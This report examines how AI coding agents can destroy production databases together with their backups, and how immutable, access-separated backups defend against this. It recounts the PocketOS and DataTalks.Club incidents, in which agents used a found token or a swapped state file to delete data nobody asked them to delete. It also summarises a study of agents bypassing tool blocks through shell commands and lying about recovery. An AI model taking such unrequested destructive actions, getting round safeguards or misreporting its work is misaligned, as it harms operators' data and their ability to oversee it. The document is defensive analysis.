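# Immutable and access-separated backups as protection against destructive AI agents

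## Backups, restore points and what an AI agent can reach

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can restore the data after loss or damage. It protects only against events that cannot also destroy the copy. A second disk in the same server protects against failure of the first disk, but not against a fire. A copy in another city would survive the fire, but if an administrator can delete both the original and the copy with the same login, a mistake by the administrator or a thief with the password could destroy both. Engineers say that copies share a failure domain if a single fault, command or identity can destroy them all, so adding more copies to that domain gives no extra protection against that threat.

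AI agents make this old problem more pressing. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database connection or a cloud provider's programming interface (API). To work on a production system (one that serves real customers), an agent needs permissions, and those that let it repair or clean up the system often cover the backups too.

Suppose a company keeps a 10-terabyte database in a single cloud account. The provider takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. every night, and the account keeps each snapshot for 30 days. The company has given an AI agent the account's administrator role so that it can handle maintenance. The company has 31 copies of its data, one live and 30 dated, but they share one failure domain because the agent's role can delete them all.

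### Backups, snapshots, replicas and archives

People use "backup" loosely for several kinds of copy that fail in different ways. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), describes backup in the strict sense as periodic copying to another set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. It is important that these devices are separate from the ones holding the original data.

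A snapshot is a saved state of a disk or database at one moment, and the system that holds the original often stores and manages the snapshot too. Many snapshots save space by recording only what has changed relative to a base. If 1% of the example database changes each day, one night's changes take about 100 gigabytes and thirty nights' take about 3 terabytes, compared with 300 terabytes for thirty full copies. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that losing the base often makes such snapshots unusable, but the glossary of the same draft describes snapshots as full copies. Products differ, so a company has to find out which kind it has bought before it relies on a snapshot to survive the loss of the original. A restore point is any dated backup or snapshot from which a company can recover data.

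A replica is a second copy that is continuously updated from the first. Typically, the main database records each change in a log and sends the log to the replica, which replays it. The log includes deletions, so if an agent empties the customer table, the replica empties its copy too. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, puts the typical lag for its Aurora database at under a second between regions and well under 100 milliseconds within one, which is too short for anyone to notice a mistake and cut the link. Replicas are good at keeping a service running when a machine or a data centre fails, but AWS warns that continuous replication may not protect against corruption or unauthorised deletion. AWS's object storage, which holds files in containers called buckets, is a partial exception because, by default, it does not copy deletions from the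 source bucket to the replica.

Operators can also delay a replica on purpose. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* describes a setting that holds changes back for up to 24 hours (the default is zero). An operator who notices the empty table before the delay runs out can pause the replay and recover the rows. But if the operator promotes the delayed replica to be the new main database, it applies all the pending changes at once, including the deletion. An identity with permission to edit the delay setting can also cut it to zero, in some cases without a restart. On its database blog, AWS calls a delayed replica an "undo buffer" and says that it does not replace automated backups.

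An archive preserves records for years, usually because a law or contract requires it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that organisations often keep records that must be retained for less than ten years in their ordinary storage, with locks that prevent changes (usually called write-once storage), and use specialised services for longer retention. An archive that holds every invoice since the company's founding may still be useless for rebuilding yesterday's database.

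### How much a restore loses, and how long it takes

Three numbers describe how useful a set of restore points is. The recovery point is how much recent data a restore loses. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. The retention window is how far back the restore points go.

Organisations set two recovery targets. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines the recovery point objective as the maximum acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered, and the recovery time objective as the maximum acceptable delay between a service's interruption and its return. These targets determine the backup schedule. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, a business that can tolerate losing at most five minutes of committed data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes.

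The example company takes one snapshot a night, at 2 a.m. If its agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., restoring from that snapshot loses 15 hours of orders, and in the worst case the company loses close to 24 hours. Copying 10 terabytes back at 500 megabytes per second takes about five and a half hours. Full recovery takes longer, because somebody must then check the data and reconnect the applications.

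Companies often combine backup intervals so that they can restore recent data with little loss and still recover older data. Chandramouli and Hibbard's sample policy keeps 48 hourly snapshots and 30 daily backups, which gives a retention window of 30 days. Under this policy, a mistake made this morning loses an hour's work, and data damaged three weeks ago can still be restored.

These figures are optimistic because they apply only if somebody notices the damage at once. AWS notes in its disaster recovery guide that, for deletion or corruption, the recovery point is always earlier than the moment of discovery. If the agent starts writing wrong prices to the database on Monday afternoon and a customer complains on Friday afternoon, the last clean snapshot is from early Monday. Restoring it discards more than four days of work, although the nightly schedule was meant to limit the loss to one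 day. If the complaint comes after five weeks, no clean snapshot is left.

### How an agent comes to hold the power to delete

Cloud providers separate two kinds of access. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane is the set of administrative interfaces used to create, describe, update, delete and list resources, such as when launching a server or creating a storage bucket. The data plane does the resource's main work, such as reading and writing a disk or storing and retrieving files in a bucket.

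For the example company, deleting the whole database server or a snapshot is a control-plane action. Emptying a table with a command in SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases, is a data-plane action. An agent with only a database password could therefore wreck all 10 terabytes of live data but not the snapshots. An agent with the administrator role can destroy both. If the company exports its backups as ordinary files into a bucket, a program with permission to write files there may be able to overwrite the backups without any control-plane access.

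The distinction can also affect what a provider can recover. In a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, on the support forum of the cloud hosting company Railway, a paying customer had deleted a large part of a database by running a command inside it. The customer asked for the kind of snapshot that had saved another customer, whose entire storage volume had been deleted. A respondent said the two cases were very different, because deleting a volume is an infrastructure event and Railway maintains safeguards for those.

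Every action on either plane needs an identity, which is the user, program or account whose authority the system acts on. A role is a bundle of permissions that an identity can take on. A token or key is a string of characters that proves the right to act, and the service that receives it generally cannot distinguish an engineer's command from one generated by an agent. A production identity is any user, role, key or token that people or programs use to administer the running systems.

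An agent can get broad permissions without anybody deciding that it should have them, probably most often by inheriting them. When a developer logs in to the cloud from a laptop, the command-line tool saves the credentials there, and a coding agent that runs in the developer's shell then acts with the developer's full permissions. Or a company runs the agent on a server with an attached service role, which any program on that server can use. If the company gave that role broad permissions a few years ago to avoid trouble with an installation script, the agent gets those permissions too.

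An agent may also find a credential it was not given. At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, a coding agent deleted the production database using a token from a file unrelated to its task, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The founder's post, in a copy on Readwise, adds that the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage volumes. A review of the permissions the company meant to give the agent would have missed this token.

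The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. For backups, Chandramouli and Hibbard call for managing backup, snapshot and replication settings centrally, separate from the systems that use the data. They also say that servers and clients should not be able to change their own protection settings. The example company breaks this rule. Its agent has backup administration rights, so it can delete backups, shorten their retention, change their encryption keys or stop new ones from being made.

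### Four kinds of harm to the backups

The agent in the example company could:

- delete the snapshots;
- shorten their retention;
- destroy the key that encrypts them;
- let them fill with bad data.

The simplest way for an agent to destroy backups is to delete them. Deleting thirty snapshots takes thirty calls to the control plane, which a script can make in a single loop. If the snapshots depend on the live database as their base, the agent only has to delete the database.

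Shortening the retention period also destroys backups, but less visibly. The agent changes one setting from 30 days to one, perhaps because someone asked it to reduce the storage bill, and the provider's routine clean-up then removes 29 restore points. The agent's record contains only a configuration change and no delete command. If the agent instead switches off the nightly backup job, the existing snapshots expire one by one with nothing to replace them, and after 30 days the company has none. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe human attackers deliberately doing something similar. They interfere with the backup process, wait until the only remaining copies are too old to be useful, and then attack the live data.

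Destroying the encryption key makes every snapshot unreadable, even though the snapshots stay in place. This is a standard way to dispose of data, and Chandramouli and Hibbard list it as cryptographic erase among the accepted ways to make stored data irretrievable. If the company encrypts its live database and its snapshots with the same key, losing that key makes all 31 copies unreadable. Some key-management services wait before destroying a key, so the company can cancel the request if somebody notices it in time.

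An agent can fill the backups with bad data without having any control over them. For example, an agent with ordinary write access might run a faulty script that rounds every account balance to the nearest thousand. The nightly job then copies the rounded balances just as it copied the correct ones, and after 30 nights all 30 restore points contain the error. This may not trigger an alarm in the meantime because, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note, some corruption produces no errors when a system reads the data.

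A small case on the Railway forum shows how easily an agent can do damage by writing data. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user called denseflux reports, without independent verification, that the platform's own agent was setting up a new program beside an existing application. The agent created a new database for the program but gave the program the address of the production database, and the program overwrote the data there. The user had no backup. If there had been a nightly backup, the next run would have stored the overwritten data as the newest restore point.

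This last harm needs a different defence from the other three. A company can prevent deletion, shortened retention and loss of the key by keeping backup administration out of the agent's reach. That does not stop an agent with legitimate write access to the database from writing incorrect data, which a working backup system will then preserve.

### What no backup can undo

Restoring data returns a system's stored state to an earlier moment. It does nothing about effects that have already left the system.

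Restoring a backup cannot undo a leak. If an agent publishes customer records or pastes a password into a public file, anyone who copied the data will still have it after the company restores its database. Ransomware gangs encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment for the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard report that some of them, knowing that victims can now recover from backups, first steal the data and threaten to publish it. A leaked password has to be changed, and a later restore can reverse that change by bringing back the old password with the rest of the backed-up data.

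Restoring a backup can't undo messages or payments either. If an agent emails 40,000 customers about a cancelled order, a restore won't recall the emails, and money sent to the wrong supplier comes back only if the supplier or a bank returns it. A careless restore can also add to the damage. If the example company pays its suppliers at 11 a.m., loses the database at 5 p.m., and restores the 2 a.m. snapshot, the restored database will have no record of that morning's payments. Unless somebody checks it against the bank's records before the payment program restarts, the company may pay every supplier twice.

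Backups also increase the risk of data theft, because each extra copy is one more thing to steal. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise removing obsolete snapshots and replicas for that reason. The advice is sound for confidentiality, but it conflicts with the long retention a company needs to recover from errors it discovers late.

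## How one deletion takes the data and its backups together

An agent can often delete all 30 of the example company's snapshots with a single call to the control plane, because many cloud services tie backups to the resource they protect and delete both in response to the same request. The request may name a storage volume, a database server, everything in a configuration file, or a whole account. The person or agent sending it may not know that it also deletes the backups.

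### Backups stored with the data they protect

In the simplest case, the original data and its backup are on the same volume, a virtual disk that a cloud provider attaches to a server. The hosting company Railway offers backups of this kind. Its documentation page *Backups* describes them as incremental and copy-on-write, so they share unchanged data with the volume and depend on it. According to the page's caveats, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

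Such backups are still useful. If an agent runs a bad update on Tuesday morning, the company can restore Monday's backup within minutes. Railway explains in its Postgres guide that backups protect against mistakes in the data, but that customers need logical dumps to protect against deletion of the volume. A logical dump exports the database's contents to an ordinary file, which the customer can store anywhere. Railway can also restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so a customer who has lost the whole project has nowhere to restore it.

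At least one Railway customer saw the danger well before an agent ran into it. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny wrote about often wiping test volumes and worried that wiping the production volume by mistake would delete its backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to protect them. Other products store backups separately from the volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backups stored in a separate container called a vault, from which a customer who has lost the original volume can restore to a new one.

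Deleting a volume can also delete the provider's records of its backups. A provider keeps a database of what each customer owns, with a record for each volume and, for each backup, a record that points to the backup's volume. Programmers often set up such databases to cascade, which means that deleting a record also deletes every record that points to it. A cascade may remove a backup's record at once while the backup's contents stay on the disk until a clean-up job reaches them. Until then, the customer sees no backup, but the provider's engineers may still be able to find it.

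### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS, the car-rental software company from the previous section, kept its production database on a Railway volume. The fullest account of the loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, PocketOS's copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway's API a single volumeDelete request for the volume that held the production database. By Crane's count this took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation.

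Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Stripe went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

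The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. In his post of Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", called that day a Friday, and referred to 23 April as the day before the incident. Some press coverage is off by a day. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, Leib (2026) describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

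According to Leib, Crane announced on that Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces an announcement dated Monday 27 April, possibly because of a time-zone difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that the restore took 30 minutes, but they were counting from when they made direct contact. For PocketOS, recovery took closer to two days. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

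Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the token on the disk and the volumeDelete call, but not about what happened to the backups. Crane concluded from Railway's documentation that the backups had been stored inside the volume and deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that the call set off a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He also says Railway keeps "disaster backups" off-site in case it loses hardware or a data centre, even for customers who haven't configured any backups. He doesn't explicitly say which copy Railway restored, but he mentions the off-site ones when explaining the recovery. Either way, Crane could not see the copy or restore it himself.

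Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is effectively "root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

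Both men have a point, because Railway's scopes limit where a token works, and Crane wanted limits on what it can do. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, presumably for its production services. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a token limited to the production project could have changed domains without also being able to call volumeDelete.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but the agent's call bypassed it. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume from the dashboard. Railway checks that the user is an administrator, marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours, during which anyone with the right permissions can cancel. The delay is optional in the code, and if a request does not specify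 it, the system deletes the volume immediately, ending with a recursive delete on the disk.

A reply in another forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that deletions from the dashboard went through the grace period but the API call did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* records that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deletion of the backups as well.

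The new delay applies to deleting a volume but apparently not to wiping it, which empties the volume but leaves it in place. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a Postgres volume asked for help in May 2026. The reply mentioned the 48-hour period for deleted volumes but warned that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume.

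### What managed databases do by default

Many companies pay a cloud provider to run their databases. Amazon's service for this is the Relational Database Service (RDS), which takes automated backups on a schedule and deletes them when the retention period ends. Customers can also request manual snapshots, which remain until someone deletes them. RDS handles the two very differently when the database is deleted, though someone looking at a list of restore points might reasonably treat them as equivalent.

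When an API call deletes a database, RDS by default removes the automated backups immediately and keeps the manual snapshots, according to AWS's reference page *DeleteDBInstance*. AWS's guide *Deleting a DB instance* covers the other copies.

| Copy | What RDS does when somebody deletes the database |
|---|---|
| Automated backups in the same region | Deletes them, unless the request asks to keep them |
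| Automated backups replicated to another region | Keeps them |
| Manual snapshots | Keeps them |
| Final snapshot | Takes one and keeps it, unless the request skips it |
| Read replicas in the same region | Turns each one into an independent database |

Replicas don't protect against an agent emptying a table, but if the agent deletes the whole main server, a replica in the same region keeps running with the data.

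If a customer asks RDS to keep a deleted database's automated backups, RDS keeps them only for the retention period in force at the moment of deletion, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. If an agent has already cut that period from 30 days to one, the backups last one more day. RDS does not offer this option for Multi-AZ clusters, which spread a database across several data centres.

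Cloud.ru's *Will Backups Be Retained After My RDS DB Instance Is Deleted?* describes the same default as AWS's. The reason is probably cost, since engineers create and delete many test databases and AWS charges for retained backups until somebody removes them.

AWS has some safeguards against mistaken deletion, but most of them are designed for people. Anyone who deletes a database through the web console has to type "delete me". The console also turns on deletion protection for each database created there, which prevents RDS from deleting it while the setting is on. An agent that uses the API doesn't have to type this confirmation. If its role allows it to change database settings, it can also turn off deletion protection with one command while the database keeps running.

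### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

With infrastructure-as-code tools, one command can delete everything a company runs. The company describes its servers, networks and databases in text files, and the tool creates them from that description. Terraform, a widely used example, records what it has created in a state file. Its "plan" command lists the changes needed to make the real infrastructure match the description, "apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes every resource in the state file. If the state file is missing, "apply" builds a second copy of everything. Running "destroy" with another system's state file deletes that system.

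Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, hit both problems in one evening. Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that on 26 February he was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

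The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran "plan" and then "apply" without it, and Terraform began to build duplicates of existing infrastructure. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them through AWS's command-line tool. While the agent worked, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and showed the agent where the folder was so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

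The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then reported that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would use "terraform destroy" instead, since Terraform had created the resources. The argument made sense for the duplicates, and Grigorev let the command run. But the old state file listed the production system, and at about 11 p.m. Terraform deleted the course platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers.

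Grigorev knew that AWS took a backup every night at 2 a.m., so he looked for the latest one, but the RDS console showed no snapshots. The event log listed that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. AWS support later confirmed that the API request was to delete everything.

This outcome fits Terraform's default, which is to delete an RDS database's automated backups along with the database, according to *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, GitLab's proposal to change the setting in its own tools. Grigorev mentions no final snapshot and no surviving manual snapshot, so his configuration probably skipped the final snapshot, and he had probably never made a manual one.

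Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Within about 40 minutes, support found a snapshot on AWS's side that his console did not show. After a phone call with him, an engineer passed the case to an internal team. About 24 hours after the deletion, the snapshot reappeared in his console, and he restored the database from it. The database contained two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, and one table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that he could have tried to recover some data for the course in progress, but that the older courses would have been lost permanently.

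He has since made copies that Terraform does not manage, so "destroy" can't delete them. A nightly job now tests whether his backups restore. He also turned on deletion protection, although he points out that anyone with the command-line tool can turn it off.

### An intruder in the account and a blank field

Neither of the next two cases involved AI. Code Spaces, a company that stored source code for other firms, lost most of its data in June 2014 to an intruder in its AWS control panel. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's closing notice. The intruder first flooded the servers with traffic and demanded a large fee to stop. Staff then discovered that the intruder also had access to the control panel. They changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and started deleting data after seeing them try to retake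 the account.

By the time Code Spaces regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, storage bucket and machine image, along with some of the disks and servers. The intruder needed only access to the control plane to do this and, according to the notice, lacked the private keys needed to log in to the machines.

Code Spaces listed "offsite backups" among its losses. Those copies may have been in another building, but the intruder could delete them from the same account. Network Computing's *Code Spaces* describes a company that was safe only while nothing went wrong at AWS. Some customers could still export their code, because the Git repositories and some of those in Subversion, an older system, had survived, although their backups had not. The company's notice mentions no copy that AWS could restore, and Code Spaces closed. Staff worked on the problem for part of the 12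 hours it lasted, whereas at PocketOS there were nine seconds in which to intervene.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its systems in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund and left one parameter blank. The tool defaulted to a one-year term, and Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google normally notifies customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no notice. As at Railway, the provider had a safeguard on one route to deletion, but the deletion happened through another.

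Press accounts conflict about the backups. ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* reported that Google had deleted UniSuper's account "complete with backups". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* concluded that the fund would have lost everything without a copy outside Google.

Google's report describes a narrower loss. The deletion removed one of several private clouds that UniSuper ran on a single Google service, in two zones of one region. It did not affect the fund's account, projects or other private clouds, or the backups that UniSuper kept in Google Cloud Storage in the same region. Google says these backups, along with third-party backup software, sped up the restoration.

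Two weeks earlier, UniSuper and Google had issued a less precise joint statement (UniSuper, 2024). According to the statement, the fund had duplicates in two "geographies", the deletion removed both, and backups with "an additional service provider" limited the loss of data. UniSuper's page now refers readers to Google's report for clarification.

Neither document lists a deleted backup. The deletion removed the running system and its duplicate, but the backups in Cloud Storage survived. It is still unclear whether the "additional service provider" held a separate copy outside Google or supplied the backup software that Google mentions. Google has an interest in describing the damage as limited, but UniSuper has endorsed Google's report. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that only an outside copy saved the fund.

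Even with good backups, restoration was slow. UniSuper had hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications to bring back, and TechSpot dates the fund's full return to 15 May, a week after the joint statement.

### Copies that only the provider could reach

UniSuper recovered from backups it had arranged itself, while PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered from copies their owners didn't know about. Those copies survived because no one using the customers' credentials, including an agent, could delete them. A company can set up the same separation deliberately by keeping backups in accounts that production identities cannot administer, which is much safer than relying on the provider to have done it.

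AWS promises little about recovery. Its reference page for the delete call states that automated backups "can't be recovered" once a customer has deleted the database. In its longer guide, AWS tells customers who have deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. That fits Grigorev's experience, but a customer can't rely on a possible recovery when planning for data loss, or test a copy that doesn't appear in the console.

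Providers also keep these copies for their own purposes, and may decline to use them for a customer's mistake. On 3 September, a Railway customer found the main tables of a live course application empty. The customer had configured no backups and asked in *Volume data loss* (pernorrgren) whether Railway held any copy that the dashboard did not show. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was healthy, the loss had happened inside the database, and Railway could not help with that kind of loss. Abdelwahab had written after the PocketOS deletion that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer. But apparently, as in the forum case in the previous section, Railway may recover a deleted volume but not data deleted inside a working one.

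Getting help may also depend on money or attention. Grigorev paid for a better support plan in the middle of the night. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and Railway's chief executive dealt with the case personally. It's hard to know how quickly a customer with no audience would have got the same help.

### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but that the agent violated both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules. In his view, a rule in a prompt only advises the model, so the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits. To the objection that PocketOS should have used a better model, he answers that it was paying for Anthropic's flagship. He leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

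Much of the coverage quoted what Crane calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the rules it broke. The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation, not a log of what led to the API call. The rule about destructive actions that the agent quotes forbids destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the tool that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API clearly violates the rule's purpose but not its wording.

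Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked the delay. Cooper described the token as "granted" to the AI, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found it. Abdelwahab divides responsibility more evenly. He criticises the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step in an unrelated task, but also accepts that Railway's token page was confusing and its API lacked a protection its dashboard already had.

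The Freedom of the Press Foundation puts part of the blame on PocketOS for deciding to give the agent access to production code. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in staging. But PocketOS did leave a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. It also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would not survive the loss of the volume, and its newest usable copy was three months old. Railway made these mistakes easy, but a customer could have avoided the two involving backups without knowing anything about AI. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the companies behind the agent, when it reported the recovery.

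Grigorev, by contrast, calls the DataTalks.Club deletion "my fault", although the agent replaced the state file and proposed the destructive command. He had let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them and had relied on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

The live data and the backups were lost for different reasons, which the argument over blame fails to separate. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent's actions caused the loss of the live data. The backups were lost because of where Railway stored or recorded them and what AWS and Terraform delete by default, so an engineer who ran the same command would have lost them too. A more careful model would have made the deletion less likely, but neither company would have had a backup that could survive it.

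## The agent as an insider with broad permissions

Companies usually plan their backups with ransomware in mind. They assume that a criminal will break into one machine from outside, work up from an ordinary login to an administrator's, find and destroy the backups, and then encrypt the live data. Each step gives the company a chance to notice something odd, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a laptop connecting to the backup server for the first time.

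The agent in the example company skips these steps because it already has inside access, like a member of staff. It uses credentials that the company issued, and its maintenance work gives it a good reason to list the snapshots and check how long the account keeps them. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token that nobody had given it, as agents have also done in trials with databases, but it found the token in a file it could already read.

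### Careless, malicious and impersonated insiders

Security teams call a person with legitimate access an insider. The seventh edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to harm the organisation, maliciously or unintentionally. The guide draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also mentions an insider's "special understanding" of the organisation.

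An agent has an insider's access but only a patchy understanding of the systems it works on. It can read every configuration file in a few minutes, but it lacks the knowledge employees gain over years on the job. The agent at DataTalks.Club could operate Terraform well enough, but it apparently did not recognize that the state file it had just unpacked described the production system.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides unintentional insiders into negligent ones, who know the rules and ignore them, and accidental ones, who make honest mistakes. Malicious insiders do harm on purpose. Somebody else can also get hold of an insider's login and impersonate the insider. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust says that many ransomware campaigns now start this way. The attackers usually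 still have to get from that login to one that can delete the backups.

Separation of duties limits what any single insider can do by splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who adds a new supplier can't also approve payments to it. The stricter two-person rule requires two people to approve a particular action. Gardner and colleagues include separation of duties and least privilege among their 22 recommended practices, and devote another practice to secure backup and recovery. For backups, separation of duties would mean that whoever runs the database cannot delete its restore points. This protects against both careless and vengeful engineers, so a company can apply it to an agent without first determining the agent's motives.

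Official guidance has been slow to cover agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. As SecureWorld points out, the new material on AI covers only criminals who use AI to deceive employees and does not treat agents as possible insiders. Rex Booth of SailPoint argues in the same article that agents should count as insiders. SailPoint and BeyondTrust both have a commercial interest in the subject, but Booth is right that when a system receives valid credentials, it is very hard to distinguish malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

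### How an agent differs from an attacker or an employee

The comparison below describes typical cases. An agent shares some features with each of the people, and no existing category fits it well.

| | Outside attacker | Careless employee | Malicious employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None, or one stolen login | What the job requires, and often more | The same, plus knowledge of weak points | Whatever its role or the developer's login allows, plus any credentials it finds |
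| Speed | Often days of preparation | Human pace, though one command can do great damage | May prepare for months | Seconds or minutes |
| Intent | Money or sabotage | No wish to do harm | Revenge or gain | Usually to finish its task |
| Deterrence | Fear of arrest, which is weak across borders | Fear of discipline | Fear of dismissal or prison | No personal stake |
| Detectability | Unfamiliar logins and connections | Usually leaves plain traces | Hides among normal work | Resembles normal maintenance |
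| Response to refusal | Looks for another way in | Usually asks somebody | Waits or borrows a login | May try another command or credential |

Agents differ most clearly from employees in how they can be deterred. An engineer who considers wiping the backups knows they could lose their career, whereas an agent has no career to lose, and a threat in its prompt is just another instruction that it may not follow. The company that sells the agent often has only a little to lose. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer paying $200 a month could therefore normally recover at most $2,400, whatever the lost database was worth.

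Hua and colleagues propose that providers deposit money in advance and pay it out automatically when an agent's recorded actions break a promise. Their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents to record approvals and sensitive actions in a structured form. Such a scheme could give providers a stronger reason to prevent damage and help a customer pay for the clean-up, but the customer would still need a backup to recover the data.

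### What 290 reports of damaged files show

The best evidence on how agents misuse their access comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents mishandling files on users' own machines. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

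The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They studied causes in all 290 reports and consequences in the 207 incidents and attacks.

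In 76 of the 290 reports (26%), the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 (17%), it understood the task but did more than it was asked to. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all of the project's code. In 38 reports (13%), the agent ignored an explicit instruction. A report can have several causes, so these shares overlap.

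These causes resemble CISA's types of insider. An agent that ignores an instruction behaves like a negligent employee, and one that mistypes a path like an accident-prone one. But in another 28 reports, the software running the agent had shortened a long session to save space, and the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text. The closest human equivalent would be an employee who forgets a safety briefing without knowing it.

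The software that runs an agent usually gives it built-in file tools, with rules about which files they may touch, and a shell that can run almost any command. In 77 reports in the study, shell commands escaped the rules that applied to the built-in tools. For instance, when the software blocked the built-in delete tool, an agent could delete the same file with a shell command. An agent can do this without being hostile, because it still has a task to finish and the refusal may look like an ordinary technical problem.

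In the reports that showed how the agent reacted afterwards, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In the remaining 11%, Zhong and colleagues say that the agent "actively lies", for example by making up steps for recovering the data. Whether or not "lies" is the right word, a company should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to report it or explain how to repair it.

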